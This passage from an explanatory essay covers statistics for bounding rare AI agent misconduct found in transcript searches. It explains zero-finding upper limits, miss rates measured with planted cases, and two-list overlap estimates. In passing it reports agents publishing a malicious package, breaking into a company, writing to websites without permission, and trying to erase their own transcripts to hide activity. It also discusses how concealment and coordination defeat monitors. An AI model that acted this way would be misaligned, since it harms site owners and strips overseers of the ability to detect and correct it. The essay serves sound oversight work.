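A perfect search that found nothing would prove that none of those 141,006 runs contained a case of an agent overstepping. But the agents might still have a small tendency to overstep that happened not to show, and another batch of the same size could plausibly contain three cases. If the search catches only 10% of cases, the runs already searched might also contain some that it missed. If they contained 28, there would still be about a 5% chance that the search missed every one.

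The figure of 30 is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many cases happened, and the true number may be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it can make some side effects look more common than they are.

The chance that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the investigator had reason to believe beforehand, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this chance is 95%. Suppose an investigator thinks that an agent either never oversteps or does so at exactly the limiting rate, and considers the two equally likely. A search that finds nothing cuts the chance that the agent oversteps at all from 50% to about 5%. If earlier incidents had led the investigator to put that chance at 90%, the same search would cut it only to about 31%.

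*Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)* reports a calculation of this kind for a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. The paper makes clear that the results apply only to the areas sampled. Likewise, the results of a transcript search apply only to the sources it sampled.

### Measuring what a search misses

The runs are easy to count, but s is usually a guess. An operator can measure s by mixing staged transcripts of known misconduct with the real ones, without telling the people who run the search. If the tour company plants 200 transcripts with unauthorised purchases and the search finds 150, s is about 75%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, calls the remaining 25% the miss rate.

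Finding a handful of planted cases proves little. A search that finds all ten of ten planted cases could still have an s as low as 74%. Anthropic's wider search found four out of four known incidents again, which is a little like finding planted cases, but its s could still be as low as 47%. That figure also assumes the four were typical of the incidents the search was meant to find.

The test cases have to go through the whole process. Suppose the selection step keeps 90% of the bad runs, the filter flags 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of those flagged. Then s is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54%, but someone who tested only the filter would report 80%. Real tests sometimes cover only part of a system. The changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that staff had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system.

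An operator also has to measure false alarms, because it could raise s to 100% simply by flagging every run. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, a search of 141,006 runs gives reviewers about 7,000 harmless runs to read, and tired reviewers miss more, which lowers s again.

Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. A blood test for lumpy skin disease, which affects cattle, detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, according to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75–80%, close to the experimental figure. Staged misconduct may be a worse guide, because the people who write it tend to make it recognisable. A search that finds 90 of 100 obvious planted cases and 10 of 100 subtle ones averages 50%. If nearly all the real cases are subtle, though, its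 true s is close to 10%.

The same monitor can also do well on one agent and badly on another. When Anthropic ran an offline monitor on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not help in every case. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's intrusion, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. An operator could run the monitor both ways, but would get more false alarms.

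Those percentages count actions, but the formula uses the share of bad *runs* that a search would catch. Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably have missed the incident, even though one flag can expose a whole run and 1% of actions might seem enough in a long transcript. Planting whole runs avoids having to convert one figure into the other.

### Estimating the total from two searches

When a search does find cases, a second, independent search can show how many both have missed. Suppose a developer searches its transcripts and finds 40 websites that its agents wrote to without permission. Outside researchers who have not seen the developer's list find 25 such sites, 10 of which are also on that list.

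The developer's list includes 10 of the outsiders' 25 sites, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all affected sites, its 40 sites imply a total of 100. In general, if the searches find n1 and n2 cases and have m in common, the estimate is:

total = n1 × n2 / m

The two lists name 55 different sites, so about 45 of the estimated 100 remain unknown. The estimate is rough because the lists share only ten sites. If they shared seven, the estimated total would be 143, and if they shared 13, it would be 77.

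Ecologists use this method to count animals, and it also works for official records. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared death records for 2015 with a count that the Guardian newspaper had compiled from news reports. They classified 599 deaths as appearing only in the newspaper's count, 36 only in the official records and 487 in both, and estimated that another 44 or so were in neither. That made a total of 1,166 deaths, of which the official records included only 45%.

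The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. This assumption often fails because some cases are easy for everyone to find. A wiki with thousands of odd posts will probably be on both lists, while a private database that an agent entered once with a stolen password may be on neither. The overlap then makes both searches look more thorough than they are, and the estimate comes out too low. If there were 300 cases and neither search could detect 200 of them, the lists could be the same as if there were only 100, and the estimate would still be 100.

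To check how much this could matter, Feldman and colleagues assumed that their lists were as strongly correlated as those in a study of killings in Syria. Their total rose only to 1,233, because the newspaper had already found most of the deaths. The same correlation would raise the invented total of 100 websites to about 170. An overlap estimate is therefore most reliable when at least one search is nearly complete, but investigators need it most when every search has missed many cases.

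The estimate can also be too high. If outsiders ignore sites that the developer has already announced, the two lists overlap less and the estimate rises. The same happens if two entries describe the same site but nobody recognises the match, which is likely with OpenAI's anonymous summaries. An auditor trusted by both sides could compare the full lists without publishing them.

Investigators cannot tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources. For AI agents, the records of affected sites would be a good third source. But a third source doesn't help with cases that all three miss.

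### Where the statistics fail

The formula for a search that finds nothing assumes that each run is independent, like a coin toss. Agents that share information break this assumption. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, what one agent did depended heavily on what others on the message board had done.

Suppose the 141,006 runs came in 141 batches of about 1,000, and the agents in each batch either all cooperate in misconduct or all behave. A perfect search that finds nothing has then made only 141 independent observations, so the limit is 3 / 141, or about 2% of batches. Another 141 batches could plausibly include three bad ones, containing about 3,000 runs in total. If the runs were all independent, the same number of runs could plausibly include only about three bad ones.

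Clustering makes a bad batch easier to spot, since an investigator needs to catch only one member. With 700 attackers and an independent 10% chance of catching each one, a search would almost certainly find some. But if they all use the same trick to avoid the filter, the search will probably miss them all.

Runs can also influence one another through the outside world, even if the operator keeps them apart. Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the company it broke into that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Anthropic doesn't say that the accounts changed what the model did, but an agent can break in more easily if it finds a way in that another agent has used.

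Past rates may not carry over to a new model. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39% and Mythos 5 in 82%. An estimate based only on the two Opus models would have been far too low for Mythos 5. Pooling runs from several models hides this problem. If only 2,000 of 141,006 clean runs used the newest model, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 667, assuming perfect detection, which is about 70 times higher than the limit for the whole set.

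Even a low rate of bad behaviour can produce many cases after release, when a model runs far more often than it did in testing. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 cases a day in a product with a million daily runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Its method is to put each test question to a model many times, measure how likely the question is to produce the bad behaviour, and see how that likelihood grows from the worst 1% of questions to the worst 0.1%. The trend is then projected to questions too rare to appear in the test. This can give a warning before anything has gone wrong, but the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test questions, and they can't anticipate a kind of situation that the test left out.

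Concealment is the hardest problem, because an agent that hides its acts lowers s by an unknown amount. Planted cases measure only how well a search finds tricks the testers thought of, and an agent may use others. It may also hide serious acts more carefully than trivial ones, so a search with a high overall s could still miss the most serious cases. As s approaches zero, the limit becomes too high to exclude anything.

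Some of OpenAI's agents tried to cause resets that would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any succeeded in the period they studied, and the long series of failed attempts made them fairly confident that none had. But they point out that a successful reset might have erased the evidence that it happened. Searching more of the same transcripts would not help, whereas records that the agents cannot reach would, because they can flag acts missing from the transcripts.

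### What a limit is worth

No search can show that agents never escape, because even a perfect search of every past run would not cover future runs. Physically isolating a machine can come much closer to proof, but then the assurance comes from the isolation rather than from a search.

A single confirmed escape doesn't show that escapes are common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability.

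Limits are still useful for decisions, as long as somebody chooses the tolerable rate before the search. In the plan for lumpy skin disease, that rate was 3.5% of herds. Detecting the disease at that rate or higher with 95% confidence, using a test that catches 80% of infections, required a sample of 106 herds. The formula in this section gives 3 / (0.035 × 0.8), or about 107.

An operator that wants to show a rate below one in a million needs 30 million clean, independent runs if its search catches 10% of cases, but only 6 million if it catches half. Better detection can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed, and it also helps with runs the operator already has. Adding millions of runs does not help find cases that the search always misses.

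The tolerable rate depends on the kind of escape. For a stray form submission that a site's owner can delete, one in 100,000 runs might be acceptable. A company with 10 million runs a year would then have up to 100 to clean up. The same rate would be unacceptable for agents that people can no longer stop, because a single one could do harm for months. For that kind of escape, a search that finds nothing can at best supplement controls over model weights, computing power and outside accounts.

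Partial assurance is most useful when readers can see its limits. Researchers who test wild birds for influenza are also tempted to report only that they found nothing, and *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* recommends that every study with negative findings also give the highest prevalence it could have missed. A developer could do the same by publishing the number of runs for each model, the kinds of cases it planted, the share of them it found, and the resulting upper limit on how often such cases occur. "We found no escapes in 141,006 runs" sounds stronger than "cases like the ones we planted probably occur in fewer than 1 in 4,700 runs", but outsiders can check only the second claim.
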